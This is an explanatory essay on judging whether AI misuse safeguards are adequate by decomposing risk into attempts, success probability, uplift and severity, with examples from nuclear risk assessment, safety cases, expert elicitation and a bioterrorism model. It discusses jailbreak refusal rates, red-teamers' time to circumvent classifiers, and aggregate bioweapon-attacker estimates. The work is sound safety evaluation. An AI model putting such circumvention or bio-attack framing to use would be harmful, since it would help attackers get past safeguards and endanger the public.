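# Breaking down AI safeguard adequacy into quantities experts can estimate

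## What reviewers of AI safeguards are asked to judge

An AI safeguard is a measure that prevents people from using an AI model for harm, or makes it harder. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (separate programs that scan conversations and block some of them) and ban accounts. When a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, its developer has to decide whether these measures are good enough to let the public use it. Reviewers who advise on that decision usually give one overall verdict. Risk analysts in older industries, especially nuclear power, learned to break down, or decompose, the risk into several narrower quantities instead, which they estimate separately and combine using a stated formula.

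OpenAI faced the decision in September 2026 with its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could, given suitable tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, all without human direction. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days after announcing this conclusion, on the date of its *Safety overview* (2026).

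Some of the evidence was numerical. On a set of jailbreak tests, which try to get disallowed help with cyberattacks out of a model, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but its real-world effect is hard to judge. The refusal rate doesn't distinguish between an attacker who gives up at the first refusal and one who works on the problem for a month, though they face very different barriers. It also doesn't measure how many such attackers there are, how far the model's help would get them, or how much damage they would do.

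### The word "sufficiently"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm. Under the policy, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reads a report on the safeguards. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and the weak points in the information. The group also considers how capable the model is and how much risk other companies' models already create. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

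OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company also commits to choosing a measure of efficacy and a threshold to meet for each safeguard it selects. But the policy contains no figure for the risk that may remain once all the safeguards are in place. One member of the group could accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of severe harm per year while another accepted only one in a million, and both would be following the policy.

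OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this version as tightening what "sufficiently minimize" requires in practice. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the misuse safeguards. The commentary is right on the narrow point of a risk limit. The wording may change, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) promised to revise the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still followed the policy's categories.

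The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has been working on the same gap from the testing side. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI asks which measurements of a safeguard matter and what thresholds on them would correspond to a given level of risk. It proposes feeding the results of red-teaming, in which hired testers try to defeat the safeguards, into a model of how much the safeguards would deter real attackers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize people for treating capability test scores as risk estimates, when the scores are only inputs to those estimates.

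More outsiders may soon have to judge AI safeguards. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September accord behind the deadline as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls.

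There is little basis for concluding that reviews like the one of Astra will soon become common. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for auditors to finish. The controls that the White House described are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, not to keep people from misusing models. None of the accord's deadlines makes a release depend on what an auditor finds. An auditor who does assess misuse safeguards will still need a figure for tolerable risk, which the deadlines do not provide.

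### A formula and three situations

The simplest breakdown has three factors:

**annual risk = attempts per year × success probability × harm per success**

An attempt is a serious effort to cause harm that takes at least a stated minimum of time or money. The success probability is the chance that one attempt causes the specified harm. Each calculation covers one pathway, a specified route from a type of attacker to a type of harm, and the total risk is the sum over pathways. Touzet and colleagues trace the formula to a 1981 definition by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick, who described risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

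Reviewers can learn little about safeguards from a single result of this formula, because some attacks would happen even without the model. They need results for a world without the model, one with the unsafeguarded model, and one with the safeguarded model. The figures below are invented examples for a pathway in which criminals attack company networks.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Success probability | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
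|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 40 | 2% | $50 million | $40 million |
| Unsafeguarded model | 100 | 6% | $50 million | $300 million |
| Safeguarded model | 50 | 3% | $50 million | $75 million |

Without safeguards, the model would add $260 million a year to the harm. With them it adds $35 million, so the safeguards remove about 87% of the added risk. This added risk is one form of uplift, which is the increase in attackers' success, or in risk, that a model causes compared with a stated baseline. The model could be released under a $50 million limit on added risk, but not under the same limit on total risk.

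The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose a rival has already released a similar model with weak safeguards, and harm in the "no model" world has risen to $70 million. If total harm with the new model stays at $75 million, the added risk falls to $5 million, although the victims are no better off. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the other developer and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The last condition is the most important because, without it, a dozen companies could each add only a little risk to a baseline that the other eleven had raised.

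Testers can compare the safeguarded and unsafeguarded models directly, at least in the laboratory. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such comparison, which the biosecurity organisation made before the release of a later OpenAI model. SecureBio received versions of the same underlying model with no biological safeguards, with the classifiers off, and with full production safeguards. On one set of dangerous requests, an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused, while the fully safeguarded versions always did. Testing only the finished product would not have revealed that the classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set.

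This kind of test covers only part of the table, however. Nobody can observe how many people would have attempted an attack with an unsafeguarded model that the company never released. Once the safeguarded model is out, nobody can observe what would have happened without it either, so someone has to estimate those rows.

### Why one reviewer says yes and another no

Suppose two reviewers assess the model in the table, and the limit on added risk is $50 million a year. Reviewer A approves the release and reviewer B objects.

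They may disagree about a fact. A accepts the 3% success probability, but B thinks it is 8%. With B's figure, the total is 50 × 8% × $50 million, or $200 million, and the added risk is $160 million. Evidence can narrow this gap, for example from records of past attacks or from a trial in which people attempt harmless stand-ins for the attack steps with and without the model.

Reviewers A and B may also have different scenarios in mind. A may be picturing small criminal groups using the company's ordinary app, while B is picturing a well-funded team with expert staff two years from now. They might give the same answers if they were thinking about the same attackers. More testing won't resolve this disagreement, and they may not notice it until someone makes them write their scenarios down.

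Or they may agree on every number in the table but disagree about the limit, which facts about attackers can't settle. A thinks $50 million a year is tolerable for a model that also helps thousands of companies find and fix their own security flaws, while B would accept $10 million at most.

Agreement can be just as misleading. Suppose two reviewers both expect 1.5 successful attacks a year and both approve. The first expects 10 attempts, each with a 15% chance of success, while the second expects 150 attempts, each with a 1% chance. Their "yes" votes would hide this difference. If monitoring then shows about 100 attempts a year and both reviewers keep their success probabilities, the first must now expect 15 successful attacks a year and the second must expect one.

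The decision-maker is responsible for setting the risk threshold, the level of risk above which they will not deploy. Even the best knowledge of how often an attack would work gives a malware specialist no special authority on how much danger the public should bear for benefits that go partly to other people. Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave the level of tolerable risk to policymakers. In the arrangement they sketch, developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with thresholds that they set beforehand. Setting the thresholds beforehand is important because a company that chooses its limit after seeing the estimate can always choose one that it passes.

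The half of the work that looks factual also requires choices that are partly value judgements, such as which harms to count and whether to compare the threshold with a middle estimate or a pessimistic one. The decision-maker should make these choices openly, before the experts start.

### Average harm and the chance of a disaster

The last column of the table gives expected harm, a long-run average. For the safeguarded model, 1.5 successes a year at $50 million each come to $75 million a year. A pathway on which an attack succeeds once in 200 years and causes $15 billion of damage has the same expected harm. Most people would not regard the two as equally bad, because the first is a steady cost of the sort insurers know how to handle, while the second causes no damage in almost every year but is disastrous when an attack succeeds.

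To tell the pathways apart, a decision-maker needs the exceedance probability, which is the chance that harm in a year goes above a given level. The chance of exceeding $1 billion is about 0.5% on the second pathway and practically zero on the first, where it would take 21 successful attacks in one year.

Attacks vary in size, so analysts replace the single figure for harm with severity, the distribution of harm given that an attack succeeds. Let λ be the expected number of successes per year (attempts × success probability), and let *q* be the share of successes that cause more than a given amount of harm. If attacks succeed independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one attack above that amount in a year is 1 − e^(−λ*q*), which is close to λ*q* when λ*q* is small. For example, if there are 1.5 successes a year and one in 500 causes more than $10 billion of damage, the chance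 is about 0.3% a year.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives only half of a limit of this kind. It specifies the size of the event (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but not its probability.

### What nuclear engineers learned

The method of breaking a rare disaster into parts that can be estimated comes largely from nuclear power, where engineers call it probabilistic risk assessment. American regulators could once argue that a reactor's containment building would hold no matter what happened inside it. In 1966 experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could breach the containment. From then on, regulators had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely, which meant estimating its probability. There had been too few meltdowns to estimate it from past accidents.

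Engineers used two kinds of diagram. One, the event tree, starts with something going wrong and branches into what could happen next. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation, the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and when it fails, the containment leaks 1 time in 10. Multiplying along this worst branch gives 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one radioactive release per million years of operation. Each probability after the first applies only to cases in which the earlier steps have gone badly.

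A fault tree runs the other way, from a failure back to the smaller failures that could produce it. It can supply the 1 in 100 chance that the cooling fails. Suppose the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails 5% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together 0.25% of the time. But both pumps depend on one power supply, which fails 0.75% of the time. The total chance of failure is about 1%, and three quarters of it comes from the power supply, so even perfect pumps would reduce it by only about a quarter.

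The same diagrams suit misuse. An attempt begins, the model's refusals hold or give way, monitoring catches the attacker in time or doesn't, and the attack then works or fails. A developer that claims its refusals are robust and its monitoring is quick has in effect named two branches of an event tree, and what remains is to put probabilities on them. (Attackers, unlike pipes, adapt to the defences they meet, so those probabilities can shift.)

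The first full application was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, analysed two American power plants in detail and estimated the chance of a core meltdown at roughly 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team also drew exceedance curves, which showed how often accidents would kill more than a given number of people, and compared them with the curves for air crashes, dam failures and meteorites.

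Critics attacked the study at once, and some of their criticisms were valid. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the overall estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. It kept the method, which Lewis's group had considered sound and worth using more widely.

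Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but in Rasmussen's trees much of the danger came from small leaks, routine disturbances and operator mistakes. That finding did not depend on the total. In March 1979, two months after the Commission's statement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. One accident cannot validate a set of probabilities, and the plant was of a different design from the two in the study. Still, the study had identified the right kind of problem, even though its headline number had been discredited. A safeguard review could likewise be useful for showing which barrier provides most of the protection, even if nobody should trust its total to within a factor of ten.

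The Commission later made a separate decision about how much risk was tolerable, which a fault tree cannot determine. In 1986 it adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents.

### Where the numbers come from

Reactor analysts could look up how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has such records for attackers with a new AI model. Many of the inputs therefore have to come from elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining estimates and their uncertainty from experts. In a common form, each expert first answers alone, giving percentiles rather than a single number. An expert who gives 0.5%, 3% and 12% as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a success probability sees a 1-in-20 chance that the true value is below 0.5%, the same chance that it is above 12%, and even odds that it is above or below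 3%. A facilitator then shows the group everyone's answers, usually without names, and the experts discuss their reasons. One may know of a case that the others have missed, or two may find that they read the question differently. Each expert then answers again in private, so that nobody has to defer to the most senior person. The organisers combine these second-round answers, often with equal weights, sometimes with more weight for experts who did well on test questions with known answers. Some ways of combining answers can hide a disagreement. If one expert's range is 1% to 3% and another's is 10% to 30%, averaging the end points gives 5.5% to 16.5%, which excludes everything the first expert considers likely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives a range from about 1% to nearly 30%, and the decision-maker can see that the experts disagree.

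## Choosing the quantities and wording the questions

Combining experts' percentiles makes sense only if the experts answered the same question. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* treats this as something to settle before collecting any numbers. The organisers therefore first fix the scenario, then draw the chain of events that leads to harm, choose which quantities in the chain to estimate, word a question for each, and give each question to people who know its subject.

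### Fixing the scenario

Every expert should start from the same short scenario sheet. It states the pathway (who attacks whom, and with what general kind of attack), the period, the unit of harm and the baseline. For the invented pathway in which criminals attack company networks, it might read:

> Criminal groups of two to ten people, without state backing, attack the networks of British companies with more than 1,000 employees to extort money. The period is the 12 months after the model's release. Harm means the victim's direct losses in 2026 US dollars. The baseline is the same 12 months with every AI model already on the market but without the new one.

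SaferAI, a nonprofit that builds quantitative models of AI risk, describes a pathway by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) counted 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks alone. In a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) cut these to nine. They favoured attacks that were already common and that AI would noticeably help with, and dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic pairings such as hobbyists attacking power stations. This selection is biased towards familiar attacks, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues accept because they think novel attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That assumption was reasonable in December 2025, but it is weaker for a model like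 Astra, which can find unknown security flaws without human direction.

A question about a period of time should also state what experts should assume everyone else does during it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, asked how severe each risk would be over five years under two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For a safeguard review, the question sheet should at least say whether the developer keeps fixing weaknesses after release.

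The unit of harm should match the decision-maker's threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for basing thresholds on expected harm for both cyber and biological misuse. SaferAI's cyber models measure harm only in dollars, although an attack on a hospital can also kill people. If the threshold includes deaths as well as dollars, as OpenAI's definition of severe harm does, the organisers need a question for each and should leave converting one into the other to the decision-maker.

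SaferAI's baseline is a world in which attackers' AI, if they have any, can't solve even the easiest test tasks used in its risk models. That suits a study of what AI as a whole adds to cybercrime. A company deciding whether to release one more model needs a different baseline, because SaferAI's would count help that attackers already get from other models as an effect of the new one.

### Drawing the chain of events

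In the example, a group decides to attack and asks the model for help. The safeguards may block the help, and the company may notice and ban the group's accounts. If the attack works, the victim loses some amount of money.

SaferAI's models have four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of getting through all the steps of the attack, and the damage. The researchers split attack frequency into the first two factors because AI could draw in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often. None of the four factors accounts for safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI model's dangerous abilities, either because they got past the safeguards or because they use a model that anyone can download and modify. Reviewers who use this structure have to add the effect of safeguards themselves.

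Any chain will leave out some events. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, studied how an AI might persuade people to make decisions that weaken control over AI. Their chain ends with the probability that the decision takes effect, a catch-all factor for whatever the earlier steps left out. For example, a director might be persuaded to cancel a safety project and then be overruled. The factor is a sensible reminder that the chain is incomplete, but an expert has little to go on when estimating "everything else".

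### Breaking down events and breaking down arguments

Reviewers can also break down the argument that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument of this kind that divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers cyber misuse. Its top claim, that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, splits into one claim about conventional attacks and another about novel ones. The claim about conventional attacks ultimately rests on test results. Developers can't design tests for attacks nobody has thought of, so the claim about novel attacks relies on the developer spotting them after release and responding in time. The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence.

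One kind of breakdown uses estimates of what happens in the world, such as "3% of attempts succeed", and the other uses a reviewer's confidence in a claim, such as "I am 90% sure that these tests resemble real attacks". Suppose classifiers block 99% of dangerous requests in tests, and a reviewer is 90% sure that the tests are representative. Multiplying the two gives 89%, but that is the expected blocking rate only if the classifiers would block nothing when the tests are unrepresentative. If the reviewer thinks they would still block 60% in that case, the expected rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 95%.

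In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in part of the cyber template. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Reviewers using this method check that the argument is logically sound, search for defeaters, and judge whether the remaining doubts are tolerable. They assign probabilities only if the argument passes the soundness check.

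The study examined one claim, that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The deadline allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Seven things have to hold: the three claims about timing, an assumption behind the evidence for each, and the assumption that no time passes between the stages. For illustration, the researchers assigned each of the seven a confidence level between 60% and 90%.

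Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to combine such figures. Multiplying them, which treats the seven as independent, gives about 17%. The more cautious way is to add up the doubts and subtract the sum from 100%. Here the doubts of 40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 20% add up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. For 95% confidence in the whole claim, each of the seven would need about 99.3% under either method. That seems unrealistic for the claim that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. With 70 elements instead of seven, each would need about 99.93%.

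The totals are low partly because of the arithmetic. Every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the result, so a thorough safety case scores worse than a careless one. Multiplication also leaves out links between claims, such as a single team and budget serving both detection and shutdown. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the figures are useful for comparisons and shouldn't be read as absolute levels of confidence. In the example, settling a doubt about detection raises the total from 17% to 25%, while settling one about shutdown raises it only to 20%. Practitioners also seem sceptical. The study cites interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, 13 of whom viewed quantifying confidence negatively and one positively.

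One remedy the study suggests is to put the probability in the claim. "No unacceptable cyber risk" would become a statement that the chance of losses above a given number of dollars or lives is at most a given percentage. To support that claim, the developer has to estimate how likely events are. Goemans and colleagues deliberately kept the vaguer wording because they thought in 2024 that nobody could reliably evaluate a quantitative threshold and that a number would suggest more rigour than existed. That worry is fair for the total risk, but weaker for quantities a developer can measure, such as how long hired testers take to defeat a classifier. It is sensible to estimate the events in numbers and to use the breakdown of the argument as a list of assumptions that could make those numbers wrong.

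### Tests for a good quantity

A chain of events contains far more quantities than any panel has time to estimate. The ones worth choosing pass four tests.

**Two experts would read the question the same way.** Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers how realistic their scenarios were. Those who gave low ratings tended to focus on how hard the attack would be for the AI, while those who gave high ratings seemed to assume that it had already overcome the obstacles. The two groups appear to have answered different questions, so the average of their ratings isn't a meaningful answer to either. An easy precaution is to have two experts restate a draft question in their own words and then say whether some borderline cases count, such as a group that spends a weekend on an attack and gives up.

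**There should be evidence about the quantity.** *Supplementary material 1- Review of SEE guidelines* compares guidelines for structured expert elicitation, five of which recommend asking about things that people can observe. Someone who investigates break-ins has seen attacks fail and can estimate how many in 100 do, but nobody has observed "attacker capability on a scale of one to ten". The guidelines disagree about format. Three recommend frequencies ("how many out of 100"), and two advise against probabilities, while two others permit probabilities. Frequencies have a practical advantage here because whoever writes the question has to specify what the 100 cases are.

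**A good quantity can be checked, at least in principle.** If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, that is strong evidence against the model. A prediction of "significantly" more damage would be consistent with almost any outcome. Barrett and colleagues had a language model play a panel of 50 experts and estimate how likely various defeaters were to hold. The panel gave a probability of 71% to a defeater that the study's results word as "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring". That statement has no date or measure, and "may" makes it true of nearly any future, so nothing could show that 71% was too high or too low. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but that doesn't make the estimate checkable.

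A quantity can pass this test even if it will never appear in ordinary records. If a company keeps an unsafeguarded model internal, there are no attacks using it to count, but researchers could still check an estimate of how much it would help attackers by running a trial with harmless stand-in tasks.

**The answer could change the decision.** The organisers can test this by running the formula with plausible low and high values for the quantity. In the earlier invented example, the safeguarded model led to 50 attempts a year, each with a 3% chance of success, and each success caused $50 million of harm. The baseline harm was $40 million and the limit on added risk was $50 million. If the true number of attempts lies between 45 and 55, the added risk lies between $27.5 million and $42.5 million, and the model passes either way. If the success probability lies between 2% and 8%, the added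 risk lies between $10 million and $160 million, so the model could pass or fail. The experts' time should therefore go to the success probability. For a similar reason, Murray and colleagues don't estimate uplift for attack steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time without AI, since AI could raise that probability by less than a fifth.

### When to stop splitting

Narrower questions are easier to answer and easier to match with a particular test or record. The answers also show which step holds attackers back. But an expert asked the broad question of whether a group will get into a network can draw on everything they know about how groups get in, including routes that no diagram lists. If the organisers ask about separate steps, the experts may each imagine a different method, and the combined answer may then describe an attack that nobody would carry out. Splitting the question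 also takes a lot of work. According to the methodology paper, one complete model takes up to a month of part-time effort from each expert.

Researchers have tested whether splitting a quantity makes the total more accurate, but an organiser still has to decide how far to split it in a particular case. SaferAI has published rules for where to stop. Its cyber report takes attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 objectives, each with many specific methods. An objective becomes a step in the model only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. If half of all attackers manage a helpful but optional step, treating it as a requirement would halve the estimated probability of success, even though the other half would carry on without it. The report also leaves out a step if other steps already cover its failures. Staying hidden from the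 victim's defences, for example, is often part of several other steps, so estimating it separately would count the same obstacle twice.

They split an objective into methods when AI helps with some methods much more than others, and they include only the methods essential to the scenario. They keep the objective whole if nearly every attacker achieves it anyway, because splitting it would barely change the result. They also keep it whole if nobody knows which method the attacker would choose, as is common with state-backed groups.

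The methodology paper adds a more general rule that splitting should continue until an expert can estimate each part, but should stop if choosing the parts would introduce more error than letting experts consider all the routes together. This usually happens when there are records of how often a step succeeds but not of how it succeeds. The paper also avoids steps whose outcome would change the path of the attack, because every later estimate would then depend on the path.

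Under these rules, reviewers should usually treat getting past the safeguards as a single quantity, even if a model has both refusal training and several classifiers. Red-teamers face all these layers at once, and their records show how long the whole set held. Separate estimates would require guessing how often each layer fails when the others have already failed. Reviewers should ask about account bans separately if the red-teamers used accounts that the company had agreed not to ban, because those results contain no information about bans.

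### Wording the questions

Here is a question of the kind that reviewers might ask each other in a meeting, next to a version that experts can answer.

| Badly worded | Repaired |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that a sophisticated attacker could bypass the safeguards and cause serious damage? | Consider 100 attempts by the groups on the scenario sheet, with the safeguarded model available to them. In how many would the victim lose at least $1 million? |

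The bad version does not define "sophisticated" or "serious", sets no time limit, and asks about two events at once. The most serious problem is the word "could", because experts who hold the same beliefs may interpret it differently. Suppose two experts both think each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success. One may take the question to be about a typical attempt and answer 3%, while the other may take it to be about whether at least one of the year's 50 attempts succeeds and answer 78%.

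"Attempt" also needs a definition. Suppose it means at least 40 hours of work on one company, and there are 50 attempts a year, of which 3% succeed, giving 1.5 successful attacks. If every brief probe counts, there might be 5,000 attempts with the same 1.5 successes, so the success probability is 0.03%. Either definition works if all the experts use the same one, but if one expert supplies the 5,000 and another supplies the 3%, the formula gives 150 successful attacks a year, a hundred times too many.

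The table lists the main questions for the example. "Such groups" are those described in the scenario sheet, and "such attempts" are those that meet the 40-hour minimum. An attempt succeeds if it costs the victim at least $1 million.

| Quantity | Exact question | Unit | What to hold fixed | Evidence | Suitable respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | With the safeguarded model available, how many attempts will such groups begin in the 12 months after release? | Attempts per year | Who counts as an attacker; the 40-hour minimum; the safeguards | Police and incident records; the developer's records of banned accounts | Analysts who track criminal groups; cybercrime investigators |
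| Success probability | Of 100 such attempts using only baseline tools, how many would succeed? | Successes per 100 attempts | Attackers' skill and effort; victims' defences | Records of past attacks, including failures; authorised test break-ins | Incident investigators; professional security testers |
| Uplift | If the groups in the same 100 attempts also had the safeguarded model, how many more would succeed? | Percentage points | Everything in the row above except access to the model | Trials with and without the model; tests of safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions | Researchers who run such trials; incident investigators |
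| Circumvention time | Of 100 such groups seeking the blocked help, how many would have it after 10, 100 and 1,000 hours of work? | Working hours | The safeguards and the speed of fixes; attackers' skill and budget | Red-teaming records; reports from outside testers | Red-teamers; the developer's monitoring staff |
| Severity | Of 1,000 successful attacks, how many would cost the victim more than $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion? | Successes per 1,000 above each amount | That the attack succeeded; which losses count | Insurance claims; company accounts | Cyber insurers; economists who study such losses |

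Together, these answers give 50 attempts × (2% + 1 percentage point of uplift) × $50 million, or the $75 million of the earlier example. Circumvention time helps determine how many groups get the blocked help at all, rather than being a separate factor in the multiplication. The organisers should therefore collect the time estimates first and show them to the people who estimate uplift. Barrett and colleagues warn that an author can give "uplift" a stricter meaning at the top of a safety case than in the claims below, which makes the evidence seem to support more than it does.

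For each number, SaferAI asks the expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order. The expert then says how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the range contains the truth. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The organisers must also explain what the range means. If an expert answers "1 to 10 successes per 100 attempts", the range should express uncertainty about the average success rate, not the difference between weak groups that succeed 1% of the time and strong ones that succeed 10% of the time. For severity, however, the decision-maker needs to know how much the damage varies between attacks. According to the methodology paper, its own ranges cover only uncertainty about the average and so probably understate the risk where a few attacks cause most of the damage. The severity question in the table therefore covers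 several levels of loss.

### Finding people who can answer

Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists this shortage among the main obstacles to expert elicitation. It also leaves open whether superforecasters, people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions, can usefully estimate how much a model helps with one technical step of an attack. SaferAI instead had superforecasters question the specialists about their reasons during the discussion.

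General credentials are not enough for narrow questions. The 272-expert survey required two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to AI governance and risk. That requirement is sensible for comparing 24 broad kinds of risk, but meeting it is weak evidence that someone knows how many criminal groups attacked British companies last year.

SaferAI kept the same experts for every question in a risk model, because estimating one part helped them estimate the others. Giving each question to a different specialist loses some of that benefit and risks combining estimates that assume different attackers. For example, a police analyst may count attempts by amateurs whom the AI model has drawn in, while an incident investigator estimates how often experienced gangs succeed. The organisers can reduce this risk by showing everyone the full chain of questions and asking the analyst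 how the attackers divide by skill, so that the investigator can estimate success for that mix.

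## Estimating how many people would attempt an attack

Safeguards can reduce the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. Some people would give up after a refusal, and others would never start because they expect the company to notice them. In the invented example, criminals make 40 attempts a year with no new model, 100 with the unsafeguarded model and 50 with the safeguarded one. If reviewers assumed 40 attempts in all three situations, they would estimate that the safeguards prevent $60 million of harm a year instead of $225 million, and that the safeguarded model adds $20 million of harm instead of $35 million.

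In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) simplify by assuming that the same number of people begin an attempt whether or not the company releases the model. They define an attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. In their model, safeguards slow attackers down, so some give up before they succeed. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and say that a developer can make all of them conservative. In the invented example, the conservative choice would be to use 100 attempts throughout, which raises the added harm to $50 million.

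People who give up on one pathway may also move to another. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on interviews with biosecurity professionals to argue that people who want to cause harm usually choose bombs, guns, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, which are cheaper and more predictable than a biological weapon. AI makes those easier too, so it may not change which weapon they prefer. If someone goes back to a bomb after a refusal, the biological risk falls by more than the total risk.

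Analysts can at least count common crimes. Murray and colleagues took the baseline figures for their cyber models from threat intelligence and past cases, and a specialist then reviewed each model. Nobody has comparable records for attacks that are extremely rare and could kill millions.

### A model of epidemic attacks by lone attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk of one such attack for GovAI, a nonprofit research organisation. The pathway covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation and try to start an epidemic. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The model multiplies six parameters:

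**expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D**

Righetti estimates most of them separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (called graduates below), and others.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with this education and enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
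| L: share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| O: share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: share who would seriously try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| E: chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: average deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

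For the PhDs, 150,000 × 20% × 65% leaves 19,500 people who could carry out an attack. At a yearly rate of 0.3 attempts per million people, the chance that one of them tries in a given year is 0.59%. The same steps give a 0.16% chance for the 52,000 capable graduates and a 0.03% chance for the 26,000 capable others. The total for the three groups is 0.77% a year. Since one release in five starts an epidemic, the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, or about one every 650 years.

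Multiplying the annual chance by 2.5 million deaths gives roughly 3,800 expected deaths a year. Righetti's headline figure is lower, about 2,000, because it is the median of 100,000 simulated runs with varying inputs. A minority of runs with enormous death tolls pull the average well above the median. The 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% for the annual chance and from 146 to 35,000 for the deaths.

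The PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the table but account for about three quarters of the risk, which a single count of "potential attackers" would hide. It would also be easy to confuse all serious attempts with attempts by people who could succeed. If the R values apply to everyone in each group, they imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, 2 of them by people without a science degree. Attempts by people who could succeed come to fewer than one a century. Righetti applies R only to people who could succeed, so the model does not depend on the larger figure. But the larger figure is closer to what police or a developer's monitoring staff might see, and an expert who has it in mind will give a very different answer.

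The estimate also depends on how much effort counts as an attempt. Righetti counts anyone who puts in at least a month, and estimates that 32% of those people would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. Setting the minimum at six months would therefore reduce the number of attempts to about a sixth.

### Checking the table

The values above come from the sections of the GovAI report that derive each parameter. The report's summary gives an O of 33% instead of 26% for graduates and others, and an L of 0.1% instead of 0.05% for others. With the summary's values, the annual chance is 0.17%, a trivial difference given the width of the range.

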